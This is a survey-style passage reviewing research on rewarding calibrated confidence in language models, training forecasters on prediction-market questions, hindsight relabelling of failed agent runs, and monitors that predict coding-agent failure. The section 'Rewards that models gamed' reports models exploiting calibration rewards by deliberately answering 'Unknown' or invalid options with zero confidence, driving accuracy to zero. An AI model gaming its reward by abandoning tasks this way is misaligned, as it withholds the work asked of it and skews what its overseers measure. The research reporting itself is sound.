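Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that updates for accuracy and updates for calibration can conflict. This is consistent with the proof that the combined reward has an accurate and calibrated optimum, because the conflict is between updates during training. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning for correctness and the confidence for closeness to a target that also combines pass rate and outcome.

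DCPO measures closeness by absolute error, which can reward exaggeration. At a pass rate of 0.6, an equal mix of the pass rate and the answer's own score (1 or 0) gives targets of 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by always stating 0.8, because that matches the target 60% of the time. Squared error would make 0.6 the best choice.

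Two comparisons of DCPO with the combined reward disagree, although both used Qwen3-8B trained on the same collection of mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues found that DCPO had a lower ECE than the combined reward (0.12 against 0.14) and a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.82). Fan and colleagues found that DCPO had a higher ECE (0.22 against 0.16) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.83). Differences of this size between reward methods evidently depend on the details of training and testing.

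In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model states separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. The reward falls if the two differ when the answer is right, and it falls as confidence in the reasoning rises when the answer is wrong. The checker judges only the answer, so the model gets no direct feedback on whether its reasoning was sound.

For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the combined reward, and its accuracy was 1.7 points higher. AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, well below the 0.72 of a separately trained predictor. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83, the same as the separate predictor's.

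Some of the improvement in ECE may come from a general push toward lower confidence. If both added penalties have a weight of 1, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.58 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Such a reward can help an overconfident model even though honest confidence doesn't maximize it.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) used outcome labels only indirectly. They sampled several answers to each question and used an entropy score to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. They fitted a curve on separate graded answers to convert this score into a probability of error. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state that probability for an answer it had already given.

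This gave an ECE of 0.07 on trivia and search questions, compared with 0.16 for a squared-error reward based on single outcomes. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the figures were 0.03 and 0.33. But the target is the same for every answer to a question, so training on it can't teach the model which of its answers are wrong. The target is also too high when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

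### Better calibration without better separation

A model can improve its calibration by lowering all its confidences toward its average accuracy without changing their order. The table shows how closely ECE and AUROC moved together in several of these experiments.

| Change | Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward instead of correctness alone | HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
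| Later training of the analysis and confidence only | HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| Supervised training on mixed targets, without reinforcement learning | Eight unfamiliar datasets | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
| Entropy-derived targets instead of single outcomes | GSM8K | 0.33 → 0.03 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Reasoning confidence added, Qwen2.5-7B | Six unfamiliar datasets | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
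| Reasoning confidence added, Qwen3-8B | Familiar mathematics | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.76 → 0.83 |

A large drop in ECE can therefore come with better, unchanged, or worse separation. The AUROCs are also pooled, so even the gains may come from recognizing hard questions.

Damani and colleagues provide some evidence that the confidences also help distinguish answers to the same question. They sampled several responses per question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, a gain that question difficulty can't explain. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the confidences were often inconsistent, with those for mutually exclusive answers to a question adding up to more than 1.

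The written analysis may also help a separate model predict whether the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues trained predictors of three sizes on the responses with the stated confidences removed. Predictors with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better on responses from the model trained with the combined reward than on responses from the correctness-trained model. A 7-billion-parameter predictor did about equally well on both, presumably because it could detect signs of error in the solution itself.

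### Rewards that models gamed

In an artificial task, Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. The model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, and it could also give an invalid answer. When the reward was correctness minus log loss, it learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0%. With the combined reward, accuracy was 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, the log-loss reward produced 59.5% accuracy and no sign of this behavior.

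In July 2026, Tan and colleagues found gaming on ordinary datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with different rewards. In the modified version of HotpotQA, a question is harder if the researchers removed relevant paragraphs.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
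| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 times log loss | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Equally likely quiz thresholds | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

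On DeepMath, the model stopped solving problems under both the full log-loss reward and the doubled squared error. On modified HotpotQA with doubled squared error, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Rewarding calibration but not correctness reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets.

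An incentive to give up doesn't always lead a model to do so. On the original HotpotQA, accuracy hardly changed under any reward that included a term for correctness, which agrees with the earlier result of Damani and colleagues. A model probably has to give up a few times before training can reinforce it, and some prompts and datasets may make such responses rare. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions under which models learn to give up to future work.

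Reducing the weight of log loss to 0.19 ensures that a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every permitted confidence. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. The reward based on equally likely thresholds also meets this condition, but accuracy with it fell by 13 points on hard DeepMath problems and by 20 points on easy ones, from 53.1% to 33.1%. Because the drop was larger on easy problems, it is unlikely to have come from the model giving up only on hard questions.

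### Forecasts of real events

Researchers can also train models on forecasts of real events, which can't be labeled until the event resolves. A live system has to store the question, the evidence, the reasoning and the probability until then. Most researchers avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved and hiding everything published after a cutoff date from the model.

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early version of this training that used questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. A model produced several forecasts with reasoning for each question. The researchers paired the forecasts, ranked the one closer to the outcome higher in each pair, and fine-tuned the model on the rankings. They also trained control models on randomized labels to distinguish between the effects of learning from outcomes and of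 seeing more information.

Ranking by closeness can favor extreme forecasts. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 5% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 30% in seven cases out of ten. The Brier score avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved prediction-market questions and related news headlines. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and much better calibrated. In simulated trading on Polymarket, its bets returned over 10%.

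They had to change the standard form of GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026) cites a proof by Bereket and Leskovec that this division can cause overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. For example, two forecasts for an event with an 80% chance might be 0.7 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 scores better by 0.08 if the event happens, and the forecast of 0.7 scores better by 0.32 if it doesn't, so over many such events their average scores are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal, so training favors the forecast of 0.9, which scores better four times as often. Damani and colleagues also left out the division.

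A forecasting model can learn an outcome in advance from documents that include later information or from original training text that already describes the event. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which generates training questions from daily news, warns that online searches can reveal outcomes when researchers test on past events. Using a fixed collection of older articles reduces that risk but doesn't address leakage from the original training text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds a problem that date filters can't solve, which is that rewards based on a known outcome may reinforce reasoning that explains the result well even if the evidence available at the time didn't support it.

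Live questions rule out both kinds of leak, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on a continuing stream of such questions and rewards them when the events resolve. But the labels arrive slowly.

Results with past events have continued to improve. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model outperformed Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters, on new questions and on a benchmark from the forecasting site Metaculus.

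In most of this work, researchers collected the evidence before training, so the model never learned how to search for it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web, read pages and retrieve financial data during training, with several filters to block anything published after a question's cutoff. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast.

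On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. This difference is too small to show that the trained model forecasts better, but the trained model cost only about 5% as much.

An event happens only once, so researchers can't estimate its probability by repeating it, as they can with a model's answers to a question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that single outcomes are therefore too noisy to train on, and reports better learning when the target is the price in a busy prediction market. A price of 0.7 carries more information than a single "yes", but training on prices also trains the model to repeat the traders' mistakes, which only the eventual outcomes can reveal.

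## Relabelling experiments: failed attempts reused as successes at another task

When every response in a group fails, all the rewards are the same and none is above average, so reinforcement learning doesn't change the model. A success predictor has a similar problem, because it can't learn what success looks like from a record with almost no successes. Hindsight relabelling gets successes from such a record by keeping a failed attempt and replacing its goal with something the attempt did achieve.

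### From positions to instructions

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm hits a puck toward a target beyond its reach. Suppose the puck stops 30 cm to the right of the target. The attempt receives a reward of −1 at every step, the same as if the arm had never moved. But the same movements would have succeeded if the target had been where the puck stopped. The training program therefore stores the attempt twice, once with the original target and once with the puck's final position as the target, and the second copy counts as a success. Because the policy that controls the arm takes the target as an input, it gradually learns to send the puck to many positions, including the ones it will later have to reach.

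Relabelling works because the target affects which actions the arm chooses but not how the puck slides. It also requires a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different goal.

Relabelling helped with a toy problem in which a program starts from a random string of bits and has to reach another random string by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so the program almost never succeeds by chance. The standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. With the robot arm, the algorithm failed at pushing, sliding and pick-and-place without relabelling, and solved all three almost perfectly with it. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after retraining with noise added to the position readings.

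The best version stored each step once with its original goal and four or eight more times with goals taken from positions the object reached later in the same attempt. Using more than eight extra goals made the results worse. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of records with their original goal, which is already one in nine at eight extra goals.

A simulator can read off where a puck stopped, but a wrong answer to a question doesn't usually answer some other useful question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, found a simple way around this:

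1. The model samples answers to training questions, with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem".
2. A program compares each final answer with the key.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
4. The model trains on every answer with its new or unchanged instruction, by ordinary supervised learning. An extra loss makes each answer less likely for the other questions and instructions in the batch.
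5. The updated model samples new answers, and the cycle repeats.

FLAN-T5-large, a small language model, averaged 27% accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks before training. Standard reinforcement learning raised this to 35%, training on only the model's correct answers to 56%, ordinary fine-tuning on the answer key to 64%, and relabelling to 68%.

More than half of relabelling's lead over training on correct answers came from two tasks in which the model has to track who holds which ball as players swap them. One task has five players and the other has seven. On the seven-player task, a smaller model trained the same way scored 68%, while the larger one scored 43%, so results on single tasks may be quite noisy.

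Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, used people's judgements of which of two outputs was better. Each training text contains a prompt, the word "Bad" with the worse output, and the word "Good" with the better one. The model trains on the outputs but not on the judgement words. Because the two outputs are often similar, Liu and colleagues hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens at random to discourage the model from copying. After training, the prompt includes only "Good".

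Human raters comparing summaries preferred those from this method 45.3% of the time and those from reinforcement learning from human feedback 30.8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred this method, by 42.3% to 29.6%, to a version trained on texts that each contained only one output and one judgement. Training on the worse output alongside the better one therefore seems to help.

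Both methods are examples of *outcome-conditioned training*, in which the outcome label is part of the model's input. The model receives the word "correct" along with the question and produces an answer, whereas a success predictor estimates the label.

### Rewriting the task for agents

Agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Their failed runs often contain useful work. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one whose price is just above the customer's limit. The run fails, but it would be a good response to a request to compare the suppliers. Ding's method turns such runs into training data in four stages.

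1. **Detect the failure.** A program or a language model classifies what went wrong and discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. **Extract the outcome.** The next stage lists what the run achieved and the facts it found, using only what the tools returned.
3. **Relabel and verify.** GPT-4o-mini writes a new request that the run satisfies, and Qwen2.5-72B checks the match. Normally both must be confident, and GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries.
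4. **Package the result.** The run becomes an example of how to carry out the new request. It also goes into a preference pair, where the run with the new request ranks above the same run with the old one.

Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes from GPT-3.5-turbo on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The method accepted 2,144 of the failures, and relabelling cost about $3 in total. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on 200 other WebArena tasks.

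| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabelling without preference pairs | 24.0% |
| Full method | 26.5% |

Even relabelling failed runs with random requests gave better results than training on successes alone, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on whether the request fits the run, though most of it does. Runs that were incomplete or broke a constraint helped most, and those that ended in tool errors helped least.

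Three annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted requests to be valid, compared with 94.1% when GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. This difference is uncertain because it comes from only four invalid requests among 137 and ten among 169. The confidence threshold clearly matters more. Without it, 15% of accepted requests were invalid and the trained agent completed only 22.3% of tasks.

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a summary of a failed run and writes a new task that fits what the agent did. The agent then attempts this task from scratch and a grader marks the result, so the method doesn't assume that the old run satisfies the new task. BREW uses these runs to write a collection of recipes that the agent can look up later, without changing the model's weights.

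Kirtania and colleagues started with equal numbers of passing and failing runs. They report that about half the failures became passes, which raised the share of passing runs to roughly 66%. These figures are not quite consistent, because turning half the failures into passes would raise the share to 75%, while 66% corresponds to about a third.

Relabelling raised success on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, from 56.8% to 61.7% with one pair of models and from 65.8% to 68.3% with another. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service agents, success rose from 59.1% to 62.5%, and on spreadsheet tasks it rose from 46.8% to 48.5%. The version with relabelling also ran the agent more often while building the recipes, so the extra experience may explain part of the gain.

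To reuse a failed attempt by a robot that follows spoken or written instructions, researchers need a new instruction that describes what the robot did. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a model that processes both images and text to generate this instruction from a video of the attempt. The model could output "Nothing" if the robot hadn't touched any object. It then scored all eight attempts in the group against the new instruction, giving each a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 for "unsure". Removing either the "Nothing" or the "unsure" option reduced the gains.

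In one simulated task, a robot had to close a microwave but never succeeded at first. Its failures included putting a mug inside and pulling the door open. Its success rate stayed at 0% with ordinary GRPO, but with relabelling it reached 60% by the 60th training step and eventually 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups and kept the attempts and rewards the same, success fell to 0%. The robot was therefore learning from the match between instruction and behaviour. The shuffling test is stronger evidence of this than Ding's comparison with random requests.

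Xu and colleagues trained a physical robot to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 training attempts, success rose from 0% to 56% with relabelling and to 22% with ordinary GRPO. They also adapted the older method of Zhang and colleagues to simulated robot tasks. After 20 steps, that method reached 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the method of Xu and colleagues.

### How relabelling changes the base rate

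The base rate, or the share of attempts that succeed, was 14% in the WebArena runs that Ding collected (500 of 3,500). If a developer added the 2,144 relabelled runs as successes and kept the original failures as failures, the base rate in the record would rise to 47% (2,644 of 5,644).

If a success predictor can't distinguish the new requests from the original ones, it will learn this higher rate and would give an average original task a 47% chance of success when the true figure is 14%. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because 47% is the correct rate for the predictor's training data.

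A simple correction is to divide the predicted odds by the factor by which relabelling raised them, which is 2,644/500, or about 5.3. Odds of 0.88 become 0.17, which brings the probability back to 14%. This works only if relabelled successes resemble original ones, and they probably don't. A rewritten request is never impossible, as a real one may be, because it describes something the agent did. Runs that succeed at an easier task may also look different from runs that succeed at the original task.

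If the predictor can tell rewritten requests from original ones, perhaps by recognising GPT-4o-mini's wording, it can instead learn that every rewritten request succeeds. It could then predict the original tasks accurately, but the extra successes would have taught it nothing about them. Its AUROC on the mixed record would also be inflated, because it would rank the rewritten requests above the failures. A developer should therefore use only original tasks to measure ranking and calibration and to fit any final remapping of the probabilities.

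The agent studies measured how often agents succeeded, not how well a predictor could forecast success, so they don't show how large this distortion would be in practice. The closest evidence comes from Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that substituting too many goals made the robot perform worse.

Relabelling could still help with a problem in earlier experiments, where predictors learned to recognise difficult questions but not to detect errors. In a relabelled record, the same run appears as a failure at one request and a success at another. The run alone cannot explain both labels, so the predictor has to compare it with the request. The record also needs runs that fail at rewritten requests, because otherwise the predictor could rely on the wording of the request instead.

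Xu and colleagues obtain such failures by judging every attempt in the group against the new instruction. The success rate is still too high, because the instruction was written to fit one of the attempts. If the other attempts satisfy it 10% of the time, a group of eight will contain 1.7 successes on average, or 21%. Leaving out the attempt the instruction was written to fit brings the average back to 10%, assuming the judgements are correct.

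### Successes that came from luck

Relabelling and outcome-conditioned training can both treat lucky results as skilful ones. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. A record of 500 safe actions and 500 gambles will contain 500 payoffs of 5, about 50 of 10 and about 450 of 0.

An outcome-conditioned model learns which action came before each payoff. Every payoff of 10 came from a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles, and its payoff averages 1. When asked for 5, it takes the safe option and gets 5. More data doesn't help, because payoffs of 10 still come only from gambles.

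The model has learned the probability of a gamble given a payoff of 10, which is 1. What matters for the decision is the probability of a payoff of 10 given a gamble, which is 0.1. An ordinary success predictor trained on the whole record would learn this second probability. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(action | outcome) / P(action) = P(outcome | action) / P(outcome).

For the gamble, the left side is 1/0.5 and the right side is 0.1/0.05, so both equal 2. Gambling doubles the chance of a payoff of 10, from 0.05 across the whole record to 0.1, which is still small.

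Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this problem in models that choose actions to reach a requested total reward. In their gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the attempts that earned 1 used the second action, so a model asked for 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

They proved that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment did along the way. Under their assumptions, which include unlimited data, this condition is also sufficient. The gamble doesn't meet the condition, because it pays off in 10% of all attempts that gambled but in 100% of those that ended with 10.

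Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the reward of each attempt with the average reward of similar attempts. One neural network sorts attempts into clusters, and another predicts what the environment will do next. Training pushes the clusters to carry information about the agent's actions but none that helps predict the environment. In the example with payoffs of 5 and 10, the clusters would be the safe actions, with an average of 5, and the gambles, with an average of 1. A model trained on those averages will play safe when asked for 5, and no attempt in the record now has a value of 10.

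Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with training on individual rewards and with CQL, a method that estimates the average future reward of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Individual rewards | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, opponent partly random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

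Estimating averages is therefore enough to solve the gambling task, though CQL did much worse than ESPER at Connect Four.

Hindsight relabelling has a similar problem even when the goal is part of the predictor's input. Suppose a program gambles 100 times with the goal of getting 10, and succeeds ten times. If it stores each attempt again with the actual payoff as the goal, the ten successes appear twice. The 90 failures appear once as failures to get 10 and once as successes at getting 0. The record then has 110 attempts to get 10, of which 20 succeed, so a predictor would learn a success rate of 18% instead of 10%.

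Choosing the new goal without looking at the outcome would avoid this bias, but most attempts would then fail at the new goal too. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried drawing goals at random from everything reached so far in training, and this was their only strategy that didn't solve the pushing and pick-and-place tasks almost perfectly. In their simulator, the same movements lead to nearly the same result, so choosing goals from the outcome did little harm.

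Rerunning the agent, as BREW does, is a better way to tell whether a success was luck than checking the old run. If a language model relabels a lucky gamble as the task "get 10", the agent will fail that task nine times out of ten on reruns. Several reruns would give an estimate of the pass rate, which serves the same purpose as the cluster average in ESPER. Rerunning takes more work than checking the old run, and could take much more for a physical robot.

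Luck matters more for language models on some tasks than on others. For a mathematics question with a fixed answer key, the same response always gets the same grade, although the model may have guessed. An agent that uses outside services can take the same actions and succeed one day but fail another. In Ding's runs on ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online services, a quarter of the failures were tool errors, which Ding attributes to unreliable services.

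### Scoring an action with the outcome in view

Outcomes can also help identify which steps of a run mattered. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) computes how likely the agent was to take each action, first from the information available at the time and then with the final observation added to the prompt. Both calculations use the original action, so the agent doesn't generate anything new.

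Suppose one action's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the outcome is added to the prompt, while another's stays at 0.9. The ratios are 3 and 1, and dividing each by their average of 2 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5. RELACE multiplies the run's reward by these weights, after limiting extreme values and discounting earlier steps. It then compares each action with others taken from the same observed state, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO comparison of whole runs.

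By Bayes' rule, an exact version of this ratio would equal the chance of the outcome after the action divided by the chance before it, so it would show how much each step changed a success prediction. RELACE's scores are only a rough substitute, because the model hasn't been trained to estimate the probability of an action given an outcome. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say the weights measure an action's relevance to the outcome, not whether the action caused it.

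With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE completed 96.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO, a similar method without the outcome-based weights. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 79.4% and 73.8%. Using only the score with the outcome in view, without dividing it by the original score, gave 75.8% on WebShop, so the division seems to help. But that 3.6-point difference is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 2.7 points for the full method.

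Unlike the other methods, RELACE doesn't create new successes. An attempt with no reward still has none after weighting, so if every attempt at a task fails, the agent learns nothing from them.

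## Studies of recorded agent runs: hard tasks or failing attempts

An agent may take 100 steps to repair a program, and only the tests at the end show whether it succeeded. Developers pay for failed runs as well as successful ones, and failed runs tend to be longer. A *monitor*, a success predictor that reads an unfinished run, could save some of that cost by stopping runs that are likely to fail.

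Researchers train monitors on stored runs, labelling every earlier point in a run with the run's final outcome. An agent fails some tasks almost every time, so a monitor that recognises those tasks will predict many failures correctly. But a question-only predictor could have flagged the same tasks before the run began. To decide whether to abandon one attempt and start another, a developer needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than usual for that task.

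### Two monitors and their savings

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained monitors with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GPT models' runs at 4,867 programming tasks. They cut the runs into 61,315 windows, each containing the step number and the three latest actions with their results. They labelled every window from a failed run "abort". For successful runs, they labelled windows "deliver" in the last two steps and "continue" before that. During a new run, the monitor scores the latest window at step 5 and every third step afterwards. The run stops if the probability of "abort" reaches a threshold, chosen to stop at most 5% of a separate group of successful runs.

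They tested the monitor on recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more. The AUROC in the table compares windows from runs that had cost similar amounts so far.

| Benchmark and agent's model | AUROC | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.622 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
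| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.561 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.614 | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.579 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The 4.5% saving comes from stopping only nine runs, six of the 119 that failed and three of the 306 that succeeded. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed, yet the cost per solved task fell by almost a quarter.

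Let *g* be the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, *m* the monitor's own cost as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successes lost. The new cost per solved task, divided by the old one, is

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

so stopping pays when *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor avoided about 45% of the cost after paying for itself, and lost 28% of the successes. This measure can improve just because a monitor drops expensive runs, including ones that would have succeeded. A developer who needs those tasks solved wouldn't count that as a saving.

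A monitor's cost matters as much as its accuracy. Liang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 judge the windows from Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified, and Opus 5 achieved an AUROC of 0.747. Stopping runs based on its judgements saved 16% of the running cost, but making the judgements added 45%, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a much smaller monitor, FailFast, with 0.6 billion parameters. They ran Qwen3.6-27B 11 times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and used 350 issues for training and 100 for testing. FailFast reads the issue and the agent's latest eight steps. It learns to predict the final outcome and to estimate how many of the issue's failing tests the agent's edits have fixed so far. They obtained the test counts by replaying the stored commands and running the tests. They also trained FailFast on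 pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one failed, with a loss that pushes the successful run's score above the failed run's.

FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens used by agents with four different models. For Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%.

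Much of FailFast's performance doesn't depend on reading the agent's recent steps. With a looser threshold, meant to stop 15% of successful runs, it caught 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs. A version that read the issue but none of the recent steps caught 44.9%, and the step-count rule caught 40.7%.

Predictions of this kind can also shorten benchmark tests. Researchers at Singapore Management University report that EarlyEval, a method for ending test runs early, cut 13% to 26% of agents' steps and predicted outcomes with 89% to 97% accuracy. Recognising hard tasks helps estimate an agent's average score, but it doesn't help choose between runs at the same task.

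### How pooled AUROC hides the difference

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two issues from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent solved one issue in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor gives every run on the first issue a 0.9 chance of success and every run on the second a 0.1 chance, without using any information from the run itself. Its pooled AUROC is 0.900, but its AUROC within each issue is 0.500.

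The 20 runs include ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same issue, so the predictor scores them equally. In 81 pairs, the success is on the easy issue and the failure on the hard one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

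Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUROC,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs are at the same task. For the Django issues, λ is 0.18 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988.

In a full benchmark, λ is close to zero. With 250 easy and 250 hard issues like these, and ten runs at each, only 4,500 of the 6.25 million pairs are within an issue. The pooled AUROC is still 0.9, and λ is about 0.0007. If the between-task AUROC stayed the same, ranking every within-issue pair perfectly would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. With one run per task, as in the StopLoss tests, λ is zero and the result includes no within-task comparisons.

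Many tasks also have no mix of successes and failures to compare. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, examined 45,769 tasks that an agent had attempted about five times each on average. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and 32.5% never, which left 17.7% with mixed outcomes. They predicted success from fixed features of the tasks with an AUROC of 0.863, but some of those features describe the reference solution, so they are unavailable for a new issue.

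### Coding agents compared on the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the formula to several large collections of repeated runs. In more than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs, the two runs came from different tasks or different models. The table shows their results for 80,036 runs by agents based on three Llama models. The prediction in the last row uses only an agent's success rate at each task.

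| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Success rate at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also retested other researchers' monitors. On 67,074 runs by a stronger agent, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run.

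Probes on the agents' activations did no better. Their average within-task AUROCs during the first ten turns were 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The test on the second model could detect an AUROC of about 0.55, so a small early signal remains possible. The activations did encode which software project the agent was working on, which helps a probe's pooled AUROC but doesn't help it compare runs of the same task.

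When the results of an agent's other runs at a task are known, the current run can add little to a prediction of its success. In a collection of runs from 17 models, a model's success rate in its other runs at the same task predicted the outcome with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features of the complete current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found even less early signal in 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. They made predictions after 20,000 tokens, when nearly all the runs were still going. In their largest collection, 88% of the agents had run a test by then and 33% had edited code. But within-task AUROC was about 0.50 in all four combinations.

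Srinivasan and colleagues trained predictors only on the differences between successful and failed runs at the same task, to help them learn any signal in the run itself. One was a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor adapted from FailFast. Its within-task AUROC over 32,406 runs was again 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.51. It did no better on tasks the agent usually solved, where failures might have come from an avoidable early mistake.

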